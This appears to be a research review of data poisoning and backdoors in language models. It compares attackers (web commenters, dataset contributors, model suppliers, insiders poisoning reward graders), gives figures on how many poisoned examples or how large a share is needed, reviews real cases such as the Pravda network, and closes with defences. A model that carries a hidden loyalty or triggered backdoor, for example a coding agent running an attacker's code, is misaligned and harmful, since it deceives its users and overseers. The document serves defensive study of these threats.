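Planting a trigger only requires teaching the model to associate a string with a behaviour, whereas a loyalty has to carry over to situations that the poisoned data never showed. In those situations, the model has to notice an opportunity, judge the risk of exposure and choose a suitable action. People who expect this to be much harder to train conclude that the attacker would need more poisoned examples, which would give a data filter more chances to catch them.

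Critics reply that a large model has already learned who runs a well-known government, what that government wants and how a covert supporter would behave, because its pretraining text is full of propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees. On this view, the poison only has to link a familiar character to a trigger, which a small dataset might do. Their opponents answer that imitating a known character is much easier than pursuing someone's interests strategically over a long period. Both sides agree that pretraining supplies much of the necessary knowledge, but they disagree about how much the poison must add.

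In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with bird names, the model generalised from a narrow task to a broad way of speaking, which gives the critics some support. But the model wasn't pursuing a goal or hiding anything, so the harder question of whether a model would learn to do so remains open.

Planting a preference in a model may depend more on the share of poisoned training examples than on their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes Phantom Transfer, an attack that gives a model a liking for some person or institution. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 among 6,000, a 40% share in both cases. Anthropic's gibberish backdoor depended on the count instead. If broad preferences generally depend on the share, someone who can add only a few pages to a web corpus could not plant them, but someone who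 controls much of a small fine-tuning set still could. The attack also failed for some combinations of target and context. For example, the researchers could not make a model love Ronald Reagan only in the context of Catholicism.

### Would a developer release the model?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the ToxScreen benchmark, argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the poisoned model would pass an ordinary audit. Nobody would use a model that had lost its abilities or behaved unreasonably. They found that models backdoored by fine-tuning with little compute often fail this test. Their backdoored models were considerably easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Compared with a model fine-tuned on clean data, accuracy barely changed on three general benchmarks, but it changed by −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

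They also think that the usual experiments, in which one phrase triggers one behaviour, are designed with too little regard for how well recent models recognise their own situation. This supports the researchers who worry about broad loyalties, but the objection about side effects counts against both groups because the experimental loyalties also came from fine-tuning.

Side effects are less of a problem for attacks that don't rely on fine-tuning a finished model. Hu and colleagues poisoned their agents during pretraining, and the agents were as skilled as clean ones. But Zhan and colleagues' largest coding agent lost most of its ability to fix bugs, as Hughes and colleagues would expect.

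How much the objection matters depends on who releases the model. A frontier developer compares each version with the last on hundreds of tests and would probably notice a large rise in jailbreaks. A small firm that downloads a specialised model from a public site may have no clean version for comparison and may test the model only on the firm's own task. A crude backdoor could therefore be a realistic threat to the small firm but not to the frontier developer.

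### Four attackers

Attackers differ mainly in how much of the training they can alter. Their goals also differ. They may want to disable a safeguard to gain access for themselves, attack one organisation, or shift the views of many users.

**An outsider who posts text on the web.** Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could poison web-scale datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much wider opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data as

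P(include) = P(page accepts comments) × P(crawler captures the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Of about 182,000 archived pages, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, the estimated share of pages where a comment could be inserted and would survive both extraction and filtering.

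An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. These figures leave out spam protection on live sites, because Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into archived copies to avoid harming anyone. The figures also depend on the filters of one open data pipeline, and commercial developers may filter differently.

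Getting poison into the corpus is easier than making its effect survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poison without a trigger, which favoured one of two rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. With poison making up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5%. That fell to 54.0% after clean SFT, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. About 40% of the effect survived SFT in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Zhang and colleagues had found a measurable effect after SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the effect may not vanish, but the trend with model size is bad for the attacker.

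An attacker would also need to place a lot of text. The weakest poison tested, 0.001% of the tokens, was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 short comments. At the estimated inclusion rate, placing that many would take attempts on about 8 million random pages, and the effect after SFT was 2.3 points. Hu and colleagues' poison targeting one company used half a million documents, and much smaller amounts failed. An outsider could publish their own pages instead of relying on comments, but would still need a great many.

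Rare strings can also be lost before training, because some developers first use a model to rewrite web text. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the odd strings used for gibberish and prompt-stealing attacks but kept about two-thirds of the claims about rival products. The poison that reads most naturally is therefore the most likely to reach the training data, but in their larger models, clean SFT then removed most of its effect.

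A contributor to a post-training dataset needs far fewer poisoned examples than an attacker who targets pretraining data, because post-training datasets are small. Yan and colleagues changed a chatbot's tone towards Joe Biden with 52 poisoned examples. Ordinary users then trigger the backdoor by mentioning him.

*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An outsider might also poison a training set without being given access to it. Developers train agents on recordings of another agent at work, sometimes on the live web. Someone who plants instructions on a web page could make that agent misbehave, and the recording would then enter the training set.

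A model's supplier controls the weights completely and can strengthen a backdoor before release. Clean training on the same task removes much of a simple backdoor, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' agents, but a buyer may do no further training. A supplier targeting one organisation can use its file paths, a date or an error message as the trigger, and the buyer's own staff or systems will activate the backdoor.

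Lazarus also requires access to the weights, but this doesn't have to come through a dishonest supplier. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could use a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well. Based on the gradient formula, clean training should also do little to correct neurons that rarely activate on ordinary text, although this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

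In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) regard attackers inside the developer as the most capable, because employees, or misaligned models working inside the company, have direct access to datasets and reward mechanisms. In one of their attacks, the grader used in reinforcement learning gives poisoned rewards. This can work without any odd training examples, so reading the data would not expose it.

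An insider can also choose when to insert a backdoor. If they do so near the end of training, the model trains on little clean data afterwards. But developers keep training their models after release, so the insider can't be sure which stage will be the last. A password is the natural trigger for an insider, since they or an accomplice can type it. Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack most clearly, using 32 poisoned examples.

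The table gives the combinations that fit each attacker best.

| Attacker | Goal | Trigger | Who supplies it | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Shift many users' views | None, or a broad topic | Ordinary users | Removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models |
| Outsider | Hit one organisation | A string from its daily work | Its staff | Left the payload on half of triggered requests in Hu and colleagues' 4B agents, after very heavy poisoning |
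| Dataset contributor | Shift many users' views | A topic | Ordinary users | Should weaken it if the data include fair opinions on the topic; no direct test |
| Model supplier | Hit one organisation | A file path, date or error message | Its staff or systems | Removed 80% to 93% of the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' unstrengthened backdoors; none if the buyer does no training |
| Insider | Open access | A password | The insider or an accomplice | Small if they insert it late |

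The table omits outsiders who want a backdoor for their own use because the evidence for this threat is weak. They could type a rare trigger whenever they liked, but Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor had no measurable effect after post-training, and anyone who can talk to a model can also try an ordinary jailbreak.

### Cases outside the laboratory

No attacker is publicly known to have planted a triggered backdoor in a deployed frontier model. A July memo from INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists four prominent cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, the attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset in 2023, Russia's Pravda network of websites, and a 2018 study on warfarin dosing. Of these, only the Pravda network is an attempt by a real adversary to influence today's language models, and it uses no trigger.

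The best evidence on such attempts is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). By November 2025, Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test how these pages affect models, because the largest suitable open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was trained on data that ended in December 2023.

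The audit therefore tested older propaganda. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published a false story in January 2023 about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the base model (the version without post-training) the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many sites in a pro-Chinese network loaded their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive stored empty pages.

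The RT result shows that state propaganda reached the training data of a major model. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on that model would repeat the claim as true, or that anyone wrote the article to influence language models. DFRLab also says that only a full retraining can remove harmful content from a model's weights. That may be true of memorised text, but Graf and colleagues' poison had much less effect on their models' preferences after ordinary SFT.

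In the closest case to a secret loyalty in a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions this case. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and there is no evidence of poisoning.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for most security threats, because narrow backdoors are so hard to notice.

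### What each attacker requires of a defender

The most useful defence against outsiders is provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of a page to spot new text from users. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. Small developers and teams working in languages with little web text need these measures most, because an attacker can supply a larger share of their data.

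Provenance doesn't help when the poison comes from a source the developer trusts. For topic triggers, a developer can add contradicting examples, meaning fair answers to opinion questions about politicians, governments, companies and the developer's own executives. If each example shrinks a slant by 1%, the illustrative rate used earlier, about 230 examples would cut a slant about one name to a tenth. Covering 25 names would take under 6,000 examples, and covering 2,000 would take 460,000, more than many post-training sets contain. The developer would therefore have to choose the names an attacker is most likely to care about. The examples would also have to resemble the requests on which the slant appears.

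The same idea works for ordinary strings. A company that fine-tunes an agent can include its own file paths and project names, followed by normal commands. It can't do this for a password it doesn't know. Forethought proposes that the defender plant ten passwords of its own and train them all out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Anthropic's experiments with German answers give this some support, but the adversarial training of the sleeper agents is evidence against it.

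Forethought also suggests distilling the model into a smaller one on data without the password, then watching for inputs on which the two suddenly disagree. If the smaller model doesn't inherit the backdoor, a large disagreement could reveal the password when somebody uses it. But small models also disagree with large ones for many reasons unrelated to backdoors.

A buyer should compare a model's weights with those of its stated base model. Harmless fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few. A capable AI agent can look for these, but reliable detection needs the original weights, according to Help Net Security. This check would miss poison already in the base model, and probably also a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, which changes the weights as broadly as harmless training does. Trigger reconstruction can find some of the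 backdoors this check misses, but it needs the model's files, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

Defending against insiders requires controls on the company itself. Under Forethought's strongest plan, nobody can swap a deployed model for another, auditors test the trained model, and the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought suspects that frontier companies currently do only the auditing. If so, an insider wouldn't need poison, because replacing the deployed model with a disloyal one would be easier. To guard against poisoned rewards, the company would also have to record and check the graders, not just the examples.

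Controls on what an agent does help against all four attackers, because they work whether the trigger is a rare string, a file path or a date. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve commands with serious consequences. An agent that can't contact an unknown server can't download the attacker's script, even if the backdoor fires every day. These controls would not prevent slanted answers or stop an agent from writing subtly flawed code for one organisation. Someone would have to find those flaws by reviewing the code.
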